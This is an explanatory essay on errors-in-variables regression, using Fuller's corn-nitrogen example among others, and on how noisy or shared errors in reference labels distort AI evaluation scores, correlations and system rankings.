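# Errors-in-variables regression and the evaluation of AI systems against imperfect reference labels

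## Fuller's model and its two kinds of error

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by comparing its outputs with reference labels, the recorded answers or ratings that stand in for the truth, such as an answer key for exam questions or human raters' scores for student essays. They commonly count any disagreement against the system, but answer keys contain mistakes and raters misjudge essays. A system that answers correctly where the key is wrong unfairly loses a point. The raw score therefore mixes the system's errors with errors in the labels.

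Statisticians have worked on a general form of this problem since the 1870s. The methods they developed, called errors-in-variables regression, fit a relation between quantities whose recorded values contain errors. A standard reference is Wayne Fuller's *Measurement Error Models* (1987). In Fuller's model, a data point can miss the fitted line because its values were measured inaccurately (measurement error) or because its true values depart from the relation (equation error).

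### The model

Simple linear regression fits a straight line that predicts an outcome from a predictor, such as a field's corn yield from the nitrogen in its soil. The standard method, ordinary least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the data points. The slope of this line is the covariance of the predictor and outcome divided by the variance of the predictor. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads, and equals the average squared difference from their mean. Covariance measures how much two sets of numbers rise and fall together. In the corn example, it is the average across fields of the nitrogen's difference from its mean multiplied by the yield's difference from its mean.

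That method takes the predictor readings as exact. Fuller's model drops this assumption. Sanger (1992), in *Estimated generalized least squares estimation for the heterogeneous measurement error model*, a thesis that Fuller supervised, wrote the model in three lines:

y = b₀ + b₁x + q

Y = y + w

X = x + u

Lowercase x and y are the true values, which nobody observes, and uppercase X and Y are the recorded values. The measurement errors w and u would vanish with perfect instruments, but the equation error q would remain. In the corn example, q covers rain, pests, seed and anything else that makes yields differ between fields with the same nitrogen.

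Astronomers call the same idea "intrinsic scatter". *Measurement errors and scaling relations in astrophysics* (2012) describes it in the relation between the mass of galaxy clusters and their richness, roughly the number of galaxies they contain. The clusters vary by more than the measurement errors can explain, probably because their physics differs. Some scatter is also left over in another of the review's examples, where all the measurements are of a single object. That scatter cannot come from real differences between objects, and its source is an error that nobody has identified. So q can include errors the analyst has not recognized as well as real differences.

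### Attenuation

Suppose an analyst runs ordinary least squares on the recorded values, and suppose the errors average zero and are unrelated to each other and to x. The covariance of X and Y is then b₁Var(x), because every term involving u, w or q averages out. The variance of X, however, is Var(x) + Var(u), since the noise adds spread of its own. Dividing one by the other gives

slope of Y on X = b₁ × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u)).

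The fraction lies between 0 and 1. Thompson and Carter (2007), in *An Overview of Normal Theory Structural Measurement Error Models*, follow the usual terminology and call it the reliability ratio, meaning the share of a measurement's variance that comes from true values. The shrinking of the slope toward zero is called attenuation. A larger sample does not correct it. Measuring a million fields with the same poor instrument would only narrow the margin of error around the same flattened slope.

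Overestimates are more common among the fields with the highest nitrogen readings, so the true nitrogen in those fields tends to be less extreme than the readings. Yield depends on the true nitrogen, so their yields are less extreme too, and the line fitted to the recorded points is too flat.

Noise in the outcome works differently, and a bit of algebra from Gillard (2010), in *An Overview of Linear Structural Models in Errors in Variables Regression*, makes the asymmetry plain. In Fuller's letters, substituting the recorded predictor for the true one gives

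Y = b₀ + b₁X + (q + w − b₁u).

The bracketed expression is now the regression's error term. Least squares requires this term to be uncorrelated with X, but both contain u, so their covariance is −b₁Var(u). The outcome's error w appears in the bracket but not in X. It moves points up and down at random, regardless of X, so it widens the scatter without tilting the line.

Hausman (2001) explains in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* that noise in the outcome reduces the precision of the estimate and the share of variance the regression explains, while noise in a predictor makes the estimate itself too small. Hausman called the second effect the "Iron Law of Econometrics". In a review of studies on how schooling raises earnings, the economist David Card found that this downward bias was often between 25 and 33 percent. When the outcome is a right-or-wrong label, mistakes in it also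 bias the estimate, as a later section shows.

### The corn data

Fuller's example has 11 observations of corn yield and available soil nitrogen. The SAS statistics manual *Introduction to Structural Equation Modeling with Latent Variables* reproduces the figures. The measured nitrogen has a variance of 304.85, yield has a variance of 87.67, and their covariance is 104.88. The error variance of the nitrogen measurement, 57, comes from an earlier study and makes the correction possible.

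The ordinary slope is 104.88 / 304.85 = 0.344. Subtracting the error variance from the variance of the readings gives 304.85 − 57 = 247.85 as the estimated variance of true nitrogen. The reliability ratio is 247.85 / 304.85 = 0.813, so roughly a fifth of the variance in the readings is noise. The corrected slope is 104.88 / 247.85 = 0.423, and dividing 0.344 by 0.813 gives the same answer.

Correcting the slope also changes the unexplained variance in yield. True nitrogen now accounts for 44.38 of the total variance of 87.67 and leaves 43.29 unexplained, whereas the ordinary regression leaves 51.59. The difference of 8.30 comes from measurement error in nitrogen, which the ordinary regression counts as unexplained variation in yield. This effect gets less attention than the change in slope, but it matters more for what follows.

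Even 43.29 includes both q and w, so it is not pure equation error. SAS could not separate the two with only one yield reading per observation, as the next section explains.

The sample has only eleven observations, and the correction raises the slope's standard error, a measure of its likely sampling error, from 0.130 to 0.166. The correction moves the slope by only 0.079, about half the larger standard error. That standard error also assumes that the error variance is exactly 57. If the true error variance were 30, the corrected slope would be 0.382, and if it were 90, 0.488. The example shows how to do the calculation, but 0.423 is not a precise estimate of the slope for corn. Thompson and Carter add that in small samples the method can return a negative value for the variance of the true predictor or for the leftover variance, which is impossible for a real variance.

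### Spearman, orthogonal fitting and the missing term

The British psychologist Charles Spearman published the correction for correlations in 1904. The textbook chapter *Introduction and historic overview* traces an older line of work that came from geometry. In 1877 R. J. Adcock proposed fitting a line by minimizing the perpendicular distances from the points, which treats errors in both variables alike. Kummell corrected a mistake in Adcock's algebra in 1879 but made another, which other authors copied into the 1950s. He also realized that with errors in both variables the problem has no solution without outside information, and assumed that experimenters know the ratio of the two error sizes. Karl Pearson arrived at the perpendicular fit independently in 1901, and a later book by W. Edwards Deming spread it so widely that many medical researchers call it Deming regression. Fuller's book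 brought the two lines of work into one framework, with a separate term for equation error.

Adcock and Kummell left that term out, assuming that the true values lie exactly on a line and that only the readings deviate from it. *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models* warns that analysts often apply the perpendicular fit where this assumption is false, and typically overestimate the slope as a result.

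Suppose that yield in the corn data had a measurement error variance of 5 (an invented figure), against 57 for nitrogen. With that ratio, Kummell's method gives a slope of 0.705, far above the 0.423 from Fuller's correction. Kummell's model has no equation error term q, so it treats all of the scatter as measurement error, and the fit implies a nitrogen error variance of about 156 when the known value is 57. Correcting for measurement error while ignoring equation error therefore makes the slope too large, whereas ignoring measurement error makes it too small.

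### From cornfields to AI systems

Applying the model to AI evaluation is an interpretation that does not come from Fuller's book. The table shows this application for a system that scores student essays, with a human rating as the reference label.

| Symbol | Corn example | AI essay scorer |
|---|---|---|
| x | nitrogen actually available in the soil | the essay's actual quality |
| X | measured nitrogen | the human rating |
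| u | error in the nitrogen measurement | the rater's error |
| y | actual yield | the system's average score for the essay over many runs |
| Y | recorded yield | the system's score in one run |
| w | error in recording the yield | run-to-run variation |
| q | rain, pests, seed and so on | the system's real misjudgment of this essay |

An agronomist mostly wants the slope and regards q as a nuisance. An evaluator wants nearly the reverse. The system's misjudgments are what the evaluation is for, so the evaluator needs to keep q and take out only the noise in the label. (Run-to-run variation is a matter of choice. It belongs with the system's faults if users will see a single run, and with the noise if they will see an average.)

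The evaluator also has to check b₀ and b₁, because "equation error" does not cover them. A system that scores every essay half a point too low has a wrong b₀, and one that compresses its scores toward the middle has a b₁ below 1. Both are real faults, but noisy ratings can also attenuate the estimate of b₁, making a system appear to compress the scale when its true b₁ is 1.

Suppose that true essay quality has a variance of 1 and the rater's error has a variance of 0.25, so the ratings have a reliability ratio of 0.8. Suppose also that the system's score rises one for one with true quality, with misjudgments of variance 0.10 and no run-to-run variation. The average squared disagreement between system and rater is then 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, which is 3.5 times the system's real error. A second system with twice the error variance, 0.20, would have a disagreement of 0.45 and look only 29 percent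 worse. An evaluator who knows the rater's error variance can correct for this. The ordinary regression slope of the first system's score on the rating is 0.8. Dividing it by the reliability ratio gives the true slope of 1, and the variance in the score that true quality doesn't explain is then 0.10.

Reversing the regression, so that the human rating is the outcome and the system's score is the predictor, stops the rater's errors from biasing the slope. But the errors still widen the scatter, which is what an evaluator wants to measure. The result that outcome noise is harmless therefore applies only to estimating slopes.

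Researchers have started to apply these methods directly to AI, though not always to single items. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks whether a product change's measured effect in an offline test of an AI system predicts its effect on real users. Each data point is one product change, and both effects contain sampling noise. As in Fuller's model, noise in the offline effects flattens the fitted line, and noise in the user effects increases the scatter around it. Both kinds of noise shrink the correlation, because its formula divides by the spread of each variable. In Schultzberg's illustration, the reliability ratios are 0.8 for the offline effects and 0.5 for the user effects, and the squared correlation between the true effects is 0.6. The analyst would observe a squared correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and might well discard a useful test.

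Schultzberg's real data lead to the opposite diagnosis. Across 183 changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of headline experiments, offline and user effects are only weakly related. Both are measured precisely, so the weakness is mostly real rather than a product of noise. A raw correlation would look equally weak in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing the error variances.

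The correction can go badly wrong when reliability is low. Spearman's formula divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which in practice the analyst has to estimate. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied it to two scores for how hard a training image is for a model, averaging each score over two training runs. They worked separately within each of the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image dataset, which have about 500 images each. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or slightly negative, and in 70 of the classes the formula returned a correlation larger than 1 in size, which is impossible. The largest was about 24,000. Li and Ni also prove that using separate training runs for the correlation and the reliabilities does not make the formula safe. Their alternative corrects only when both reliabilities pass a significance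 test, and then divides by cautious upper estimates of them. On all 50,000 training images together, it raises the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. The corn nitrogen measurements, with a reliability ratio of 0.813, are reliable enough to avoid this problem, but an evaluator's two quick ratings per item may not be.

When a regression has more than one predictor, noise in one can make another appear to have an effect it doesn't have. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, warn that familiarity with the one-predictor case gives analysts a false sense of security, because they expect noise only to weaken relations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI grader gives higher scores to longer answers, regardless of quality, and regresses the grader's score on a human quality label and on length. Length actually has no effect, but it has a correlation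 of 0.5 with quality, and the quality label has a reliability ratio of 0.8. With quality and length in standard units and a true quality effect of 1, Brunner and Austin's formula gives a length effect of 0.125. The noisy label captures only part of quality, and the regression attributes some of the remainder to length. In their simulations, noise of this kind often produced false discoveries. In one case with 250 observations, both predictors had a reliability of 0.90, the first explained half the outcome's variance, and the correlation between them was the strongest in the published table. A test that should have raised a false alarm 5 percent of the time did so 59 percent of the time.

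The corrections above also assume that a label equals the true value plus noise. This assumption fails if a benchmark labels every problem with its category's average difficulty, because each problem's true difficulty then scatters around its label. *Measurement errors and scaling relations in astrophysics* calls this Berkson error. It does not flatten the slope, because the deviations are unrelated to the label, so applying the corrections would make the slope too steep.

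The assumption most likely to fail in AI evaluation is that the label's error is unrelated to the system's. According to SAS's manual, analysts must justify this assumption from what they know about the measurement process. This is easy for corn, because a laboratory's mistake about a soil sample cannot affect how the corn grew. But a human rater and an AI system may both overrate the same fluent essay that gets its facts wrong. Then u and q rise together, the two scores agree more than the system's accuracy warrants, and subtracting the rater's error variance makes the system look even better.

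## What can be recovered from scores on a scale

The corrections in the previous section relied on a number from outside the data, such as the error variance of 57 for soil nitrogen. Statisticians call a quantity identified if an analyst with unlimited data could work it out under the model's assumptions. With numerical scores, counting shows which quantities are identified.

### Five unknowns and three observed numbers

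With one reading of X and one of Y per item, and with all the errors unrelated to each other and to x, the model implies three equations:

Var(X) = Var(x) + Var(u)

Var(Y) = b₁²Var(x) + Var(q) + Var(w)

Cov(X, Y) = b₁Var(x)

The analyst can compute the left-hand sides from the data. The right-hand sides contain five unknowns: the slope b₁ and the variances of x, u, q and w. (The two means add two equations but also two unknowns, b₀ and the mean of x.) When SAS runs this model on the corn data, it warns that there are five parameters to estimate from only three observed elements.

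Each row below reproduces the observed variances and covariance of the corn data exactly.

| Slope | Variance of true nitrogen | Nitrogen error variance | Equation error variance | Yield error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.344 | 304.85 | 0 | 51.59 | 0 |
| 0.423 | 247.85 | 57 | 43.29 | 0 |
| 0.423 | 247.85 | 57 | 0 | 43.29 |
| 0.836 | 125.47 | 179.39 | 0 | 0 |

If the data follow a normal distribution, their means, variances and covariance are all that anyone can learn from them, so no other method could choose between the rows. The textbook chapter *Regression with measurement error* explains that when an analyst fits an unidentified model by computer, infinitely many parameter values fit equally well. Good software detects this and issues a warning, but cruder software reports whichever of those values its search reached first as the estimate.

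The equations still rule out some values, because a variance cannot be negative. The slope for corn must lie between 0.344, its value if the nitrogen readings are perfect, and 0.836, its value if nitrogen error causes all the scatter. The equation error variance could be anything from 0 to 51.59.

Klepper and Leamer (1984), in *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables*, worked out when the true coefficients can be bounded in a regression with several predictors. The analyst regresses each variable on all the others, then rearranges every fitted equation to predict the original outcome, Y. If each predictor's coefficient keeps the same sign in all the regressions, the true coefficients lie in the region that the fitted ones enclose. If any sign changes, the true coefficients cannot be bounded.

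A coefficient's sign can easily change from one regression to another. In the previous section, an AI grader's scores seemed to depend on answer length. If we replace length with a noisy rating of fluency that has the same variance and covariances, and the grader's equation error variance is 0.10, the three regressions give fluency coefficients of 0.125, −0.067 and 3. Without outside information, an evaluator could not tell whether the grader rewards or penalizes fluency.

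If the true predictor has a skewed distribution and the errors are independent, averages of products of three deviations supply extra equations that can help estimate the slope. These averages are unstable in small samples. Gillard describes simulations in which the best estimator of this type performed well with 50 observations and badly with 25, and the corn data have 11.

Even this does not separate equation error from measurement error in Y, because q and w enter the model only as the sum q + w. *Regression with measurement error* treats this as harmless because it focuses on the slope, but an evaluator needs q on its own. To get its software to run, SAS fixes the nitrogen error variance at 57 and the equation error variance at zero. The slope is again 0.423, and all the remaining variance, 43.29, is attributed to measurement error in yield. The manual calls setting the equation error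 variance to zero a risky assumption. The third row of the table shows the resulting estimates, but those in the second row fit the data equally well.

### Where the missing numbers can come from

An analyst who knows the nitrogen error variance can solve for the slope, the variance of true nitrogen, and the sum of the equation error variance and the yield error variance. Splitting that sum requires knowing the yield error variance. If it were 20 (an invented figure), the equation error variance would be 43.29 − 20 = 23.29. Astronomers often know the error variances of both the predictor and the outcome, because their instruments come with known error sizes. For an exact predictor, Akritas and Bershady (1996), in *Linear Regression for Astronomical Data with Measurement Errors and Intrinsic Scatter*, subtract the average error variance of the outcome from the variance of the residuals, which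 are the vertical distances from the points to the fitted line.

Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in course notes on measurement error, list three sources for the error variance of a predictor. They prefer a subsample in which somebody observes the true value, and otherwise suggest repeated readings or a similar earlier study. The error variance can occasionally be derived from theory too. SAS adapts an example from Fuller's book that uses counts of two kinds of cells in spleen samples. If such counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random counts, their square roots have an error variance of about 0.25 whatever the true count. If a system attempts a task 20 times, the binomial formula gives the sampling variance of its success rate.

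#### Known reliability

The reliability ratio of X gives its error variance, since Var(u) is the variance of the readings times one minus the ratio. But the ratio carries over from one study to another less well than the error variance does, because it also depends on how much the true values vary. A rater with an error variance of 0.25 has a reliability ratio of 0.8 on essays whose true quality has a variance of 1. If the same rater makes errors of the same size on a batch of uniformly good essays, with a true variance of 0.25, the ratio is 0.5. An evaluator who uses a published reliability figure should check that the true quality of the items in that study varied about as much as that of the new items.

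#### Repeated readings

Suppose two raters score each essay, with unrelated errors of equal variance. True quality is then all their ratings have in common, so the covariance between the ratings is Var(x) and their correlation is the reliability ratio. Half the average squared difference between the ratings gives the error variance, Var(u).

Running the system twice on each essay does the same for w, and the two kinds of repetition together solve the whole problem. Take the essay scorer from the previous section and add run-to-run variation with a variance of 0.05. The evaluator would observe these five quantities:

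- The variance of the ratings is 1.25.
- The covariance between two ratings of the same essay is 1.00.
- The variance of the system's scores is 1.15.
- The covariance between two runs on the same essay is 1.10.
- The covariance between ratings and scores is 1.00.

True quality therefore has a variance of 1.00, and the rater's error has a variance of 1.25 − 1.00 = 0.25. The slope is 1.00 / 1.00 = 1. The run-to-run variance is 1.15 − 1.10 = 0.05. The two runs share true quality and the system's misjudgment of the essay, so the equation error variance is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10. With five equations for five unknowns, the evaluator can solve for all of them without knowing the true quality of any essay.

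Warton, Wright and colleagues (2006) point out in *Bivariate line-fitting methods for allometry*, a review of how biologists relate body measurements to each other, that repeated measurements can be used to estimate only measurement error. Humans have unusually large brains for their body mass, and weighing more human brains would not move our species closer to the line fitted to mammals. Equation error is the scatter around the line that remains after the analyst subtracts measurement error.

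The evaluator also needs the errors in repeated scores to be independent of each other. *Regression with measurement error* gives the example of people who take a test twice and remember their wrong answers and lucky guesses. Their errors recur, so the two scores agree too closely and the estimated reliability is too high. The same problem arises when a rater scores an essay again a week later and still dislikes its opening.

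#### Spearman's correction

Repeated readings also provide what Spearman's correction for correlations needs. Unrelated measurement errors leave the covariance between X and Y alone but inflate both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). Each true standard deviation equals the observed one times the square root of that variable's reliability ratio. Substituting these into the definition of a correlation gives

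corr(x, y) = corr(X, Y) / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

In the essay example the observed correlation is 1.00 / √(1.25 × 1.15) = 0.834. The reliability ratios are 0.80 for the ratings and 1.10 / 1.15 = 0.957 for the scores, so the corrected correlation is 0.953. Its square is 0.909, and the remaining 9.1 percent is equation error, which accounts for 0.10 of the 1.10 variance in the system's average scores. A corrected correlation below 1 is evidence of real misjudgment, provided the reliabilities are right. The formula can fail badly when the reliabilities are poorly estimated, as Li and Ni's results showed.

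#### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is a third quantity, Z, that is related to the true predictor but not to the measurement errors or the equation error. Then Cov(Y, Z) = b₁Cov(x, Z) and Cov(X, Z) = Cov(x, Z), so dividing one by the other gives the slope:

b₁ = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(X, Z).

The economist Philip Wright introduced the method in a 1928 book on tariffs. *Regression with measurement error* illustrates it with the effect of income on credit card debt. Education, illness and many other things affect both, and people misreport both. The chapter proposes studying only real estate agents and using the median resale price of homes in each agent's district as the instrument. Agents earn commissions, so house prices affect their incomes, but prices have little to do with an agent's personal habits.

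A second rating can serve as an instrument for the first, even if the two raters make errors of different sizes. Other instruments are harder to find. A student's course grade is related to essay quality, but students with high grades may also write fluent prose that an AI scorer overrates. The grade would then be related to q, which would bias the slope. Gillard says that good instruments are difficult to obtain, and Carroll and Ruppert note that the method is often the least informative because its estimates vary so much.

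An analyst also cannot make an instrument out of the noisy reading itself. One old method splits the items at the median of X and draws a line through the averages of the two halves, which amounts to using "above or below the median" as the instrument. Because measurement error affects which half an item falls into, the method generally underestimates the slope.

Even a perfect instrument leaves q and w combined. The evaluator still needs repeated runs or some other source for Var(w).

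#### Trusted labels

If experts establish the true values for a random sample of items, the evaluator can calculate the rater's error and the system's error on each one, and from these the two error variances and the covariance between the errors. Two ordinary ratings per item do not provide that covariance.

*Regression with measurement error* cautions that measurements described as a gold standard are seldom free of error. Suppose an ordinary rater has a true reliability ratio of 0.8, the expert labels have a ratio of 0.95, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. The squared correlation between the two sets of labels is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, which slightly understates the rater's reliability. If the experts and the rater make the same mistakes, the squared correlation can exceed 0.8.

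### Why orthogonal and Deming regression overcorrect

Deming regression, which is Kummell's method from the previous section, needs more outside information than the ratio of the two measurement error variances, which is all the analyst supplies. It also assumes that there is no equation error. That assumption reduces the unknowns from five to four, and the ratio reduces them to three.

In *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models*, Carroll and Ruppert warned in 1996 that analysts often estimate this ratio, sometimes informally, without considering equation error. The overcorrection for corn is smaller with a yield error variance of 20 than with the 5 in the previous section, but it remains. The ratio of yield error variance to nitrogen error variance is 20 / 57 = 0.351, and the slope is 0.507 instead of 0.423. Both error variances in the ratio were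 correct, but the fit inflates them by the same factor, to about 34 for yield and 98 for nitrogen.

The fit would return 0.423 only if the analyst included equation error with the yield error, which would make the ratio 43.29 / 57 = 0.759. A smaller ratio makes the line too steep, and a larger one makes it too flat. Plain orthogonal regression, with a ratio of 1, gives 0.404 for the corn data and so corrects too little, but this result would change if yield were recorded in different units. Carroll and Ruppert also discuss a geology example where the method can err in either direction, depending on the sizes of the variances.

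Warton and colleagues describe a case from biology in which Harvey and Pagel carefully estimated the measurement error variances and used their ratio in this way. Harvey and Pagel had no estimate of equation error, so they in effect assumed that it was zero or proportional to measurement error. In studies of body size, equation error is often much larger than measurement error. Warton and colleagues suggest that it would then be more reasonable to ignore measurement error than equation error.

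An evaluator makes the same assumption by treating a human and an AI system as two noisy instruments reading the same scale. In the essay example without run-to-run variation, the system's measurement error variance is zero, so the ratio is zero. Deming regression then gives a slope of 1.10 / 1.00 = 1.10. The system's true slope is 1, but it appears to exaggerate differences in quality by 10 percent because the method attributes its misjudgments to the human rater.

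### Squared error against a noisy label

Evaluators often skip the regression and report a mean squared error, the average squared difference between the system's score M and the label H. If T is the true value, the label is H = T + u. Let e = M − T be the system's true error. Then M − H = e − u, and squaring and averaging gives

average of (M − H)² = average of e² + Var(u) − 2Cov(e, u),

provided the label errors average zero. The observed error equals the true error plus the label noise, minus twice the covariance between the system's error and the label's. The true error here includes everything wrong with the system: its equation error, a wrong intercept or slope, and any run-to-run variation in M.

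Suppose the observed mean squared error is 0.50 and the label noise has a variance of 0.30. If the system's errors and the label errors are uncorrelated, the system's true mean squared error is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. If their covariance is 0.05, it is 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30, so a correlation of only 0.17 between the errors raises the true error by half. If the evaluator knows nothing about the covariance, the true error could be anywhere from 0.03 to 1.57. The extremes are implausible because they require perfectly correlated errors, but the observed 0.50 does not rule them out.

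When two systems are scored against the same labels, the label noise adds the same amount to both scores and cancels from the comparison. The covariance between a system's error and the label's error cancels only if it is equal for both systems. Suppose the label noise adds 0.30 to each score. System A has a true error of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.08, perhaps because its developers trained it on ratings from the people who produced the labels. System B has a true error of 0.20 and a covariance of zero. The observed errors are 0.25 + 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.39 for A and 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 for B. A has the lower observed error despite its higher true error, and subtracting 0.30 from both scores does not change the order.

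Errors can be related even without shared training. Carroll and Ruppert consider a nutrition study that compares a food questionnaire with telephone interviews about what the same women ate. They suspect a complex error structure because the questionnaire relies on self-report. The interviews also rely on self-report, and a woman who understates how much fatty food she eats on the questionnaire may well do the same in the interviews.

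A rating scale's limits can make a rater's errors covary with a system's errors even if the two have no misconceptions in common. If the top score is 6, a rater cannot overrate an essay that deserves a 6, so rating errors at the top of the scale are zero or negative. A system that compresses its scores toward the middle also errs downward there. At the bottom, both err upward.

### Graders who share errors

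Adding graders helps when each has separate faults. Ting (2025), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, simulates five telescopes that measure the velocities of 20 stars. Each telescope has its own distortions, such as those caused by temperature. Because the telescopes observe the same stars, a single regression can estimate the distortions and the velocities together. It recovers the velocities with a typical error of 0.014 km/s, although each reading has random noise of 0.1 km/s. But if every reading from every telescope were 1 km/s too high, the same regression would estimate every star's velocity as 1 km/s too high, and the telescopes' readings would agree as well as before.

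Errors that vary from item to item can go undetected in the same way. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, each grader's errors have a variance of 1, and any two graders' errors have a covariance of 0.5 because the same features of an essay mislead all of them. Each grader's scores then have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and any two graders' scores have a covariance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Suppose instead that true quality has a variance of 1.5 and the graders' errors are independent, each with a variance of 0.5. Each grader's scores then have a variance of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the covariance between graders is 1.5. If scores are normally distributed with equal means, they have the same distribution in both situations, for any number of graders and essays. But a single grader's reliability ratio is 0.5 in the first situation and 0.75 in the second. An evaluator who assumes conditional independence,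 meaning that the graders' errors are unrelated once the true value is known, will report 0.75 in both.

This matters for scoring a system. Suppose the shared-error version is the true one, and the evaluator uses the average of five graders as the label. Assuming independence, the evaluator puts the label's error variance at 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. It is actually 0.6, because averaging reduces the individual errors to 0.1 but leaves the shared 0.5 untouched. Consider two systems that both have a true mean squared error of 0.6:

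- One system's errors are unrelated to the graders'. Its observed error is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the evaluator subtracts 0.1 and reports 1.1.
- The other system makes the graders' shared error in full, plus independent errors with a variance of 0.1. The shared part cancels, so its observed error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the evaluator reports 0.1.

The reported errors differ by a factor of eleven for two equally accurate systems.

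### The effective number of graders

The loss from shared error has a simple formula. Suppose k graders have the same error variance, σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of their errors contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the error variance of their average:

σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The average of n independent graders would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of graders:

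n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

As k grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/r. In the example above, r is 0.5, so five graders are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and no panel can be equivalent to more than 2. With r at 0.1, ten graders are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones and a hundred to 9.2, and the ceiling is 10. If r differs between pairs of graders, the formula uses the average over all pairs, so replacing one grader with a less similar one can help more than adding several similar ones.

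The r in this formula is the correlation between errors, not between scores. The graders' scores in the example have a correlation of 0.75 whether their errors have a correlation of 0.5 or zero. The same scores are therefore compatible with an effective number that never exceeds 2 and with one that grows without limit. To calculate the effective number, an evaluator needs trusted labels or an assumption about how the errors are related.

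### Correlated errors with a known covariance

Fuller's framework does not require unrelated errors. His estimators also work with correlated ones, as long as the analyst knows the covariance. Akritas and Bershady give a version for astronomy, which in Fuller's notation is

b₁ = (Cov(X, Y) − Cov(u, w)) / (Var(X) − Var(u)).

The denominator subtracts the noise from the variance of the predictor, as before, and the numerator subtracts the part of the covariance that comes from correlated errors. If the system's equation error is correlated with the label's error, Cov(u, q) must also be subtracted from the numerator.

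One application is the relation between the brightness of spiral galaxies and how fast they rotate. Astronomers have to correct both measurements for the galaxy's tilt toward Earth, so a mistake about the tilt affects both. An astronomer who knows how uncertain the tilt is can calculate the resulting covariance between the two errors and subtract it. No comparable calculation exists for the error that a human rater and an AI system share when both overrate fluent essays.

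Guessing the error covariance is a poor substitute for estimating it, because the corrected slope depends on its value. In the corn data, an error covariance of 10 rather than zero would lower the corrected slope from 0.423 to 0.383. If the nitrogen error variance is 57 but the covariance is unknown, the data are consistent with any slope from 0.147 to 0.541. This range is wider than the gap between the uncorrected and corrected slopes, and a larger sample would not narrow it.

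## What can be recovered from right-or-wrong labels

Many evaluations use only two categories, such as whether an exam answer is right or wrong, or whether a scan shows a tumor. Fuller's model assumes that measurement error is unrelated to the true value, which is impossible with two categories. If they are coded as 1 and 0, any error on a true 1 must be -1 and any error on a true 0 must be +1, so the error is negatively correlated with the true value.

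This invalidates the arithmetic of the previous sections. Suppose half the items are truly 1 and a grader mislabels 10 percent of the 1s and 10 percent of the 0s. Half the labels are still 1, so they have the same variance as the true values, 0.25, even though the errors have a variance of 0.10. Subtracting the error variance from the label variance, as Fuller's correction does for corn, would give 0.15 for the variance of the true values instead of 0.25.

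Noise in the outcome also biases the slope when labels are right-or-wrong. The grader assigns a 1 to 90 percent of the true 1s and 10 percent of the true 0s, so a difference of 1 in the true value becomes an average difference of 0.8 in the label. Every slope with this label as the outcome is multiplied by the same factor, which equals sensitivity (the share of true 1s labeled 1) plus specificity (the share of true 0s labeled 0) minus one. If a system's accuracy falls by 10 points between short and long questions, its accuracy measured with the grader's labels will fall by 8.

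Agreement between graders is also hard to interpret. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, point out that kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, depends on how common the category is. If two graders make independent errors and each has a sensitivity and specificity of 95 percent, their kappa is 0.81 when half the items are positive and 0.45 when 5 percent are. Two people checking the answers of a system that is nearly always right may therefore look unreliable even if they are as accurate as they would be with a system that is right half the time.

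### From observed accuracy to true accuracy

Let A be a system's true accuracy and e the share of reference labels that are wrong. With two possible answers, the system scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong. If their errors are independent, these happen on A(1 − e) and (1 − A)e of the items, so

observed accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e.

Solving for A gives (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). A system that scores 92 percent against labels with a 5 percent error rate has a true accuracy of 0.87 / 0.90 = 96.7 percent. A perfect system would score 95 percent against the same labels. With more than two possible answers, the system and the label can both be wrong without agreeing, but this changes the estimate little here. It is 96.8 percent with four options and evenly spread errors.

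Without independence, the evaluator needs to know how often the system repeats the label's mistakes. Let m be the share of items on which it does. The scoring is correct wherever the label is correct. On a mislabeled item, the system either repeats the mistake and gains a point it doesn't deserve, or answers correctly and loses one it does. Adding up the two effects gives

A = observed accuracy + e − 2m.

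Since m lies between 0 and e, true accuracy lies within e of observed accuracy. For the system that scored 92 percent, true accuracy is between 87 and 97 percent. Assuming independence makes m equal to (1 − A)e, or about 0.17 percent of items, and gives the estimate of 96.7 percent, so it is close to the most favorable assumption the data allow.

Written in terms of error rates, this is the squared-error identity from the previous section, with 2m in place of twice the covariance.

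As with scores on a scale, shared errors can reverse a ranking. With 5 percent of the labels wrong, a 95-percent-accurate system whose errors are independent of the label errors scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 percent. A 93-percent-accurate system that repeats every label error is wrong on the 5 percent of items with bad labels and on another 2 percent. Only those 2 percent count against it, so it scores 98 percent.

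A score above 95 percent on this test should make the evaluator suspicious, because a system can reach it only by repeating some of the label errors. A system that scores 98 percent must repeat them on at least 3 percent of the items, so its true accuracy is at most 97 percent. An evaluator who knows e but not m can be sure which of two systems is better only if their scores differ by more than 2e, which is 10 points here.

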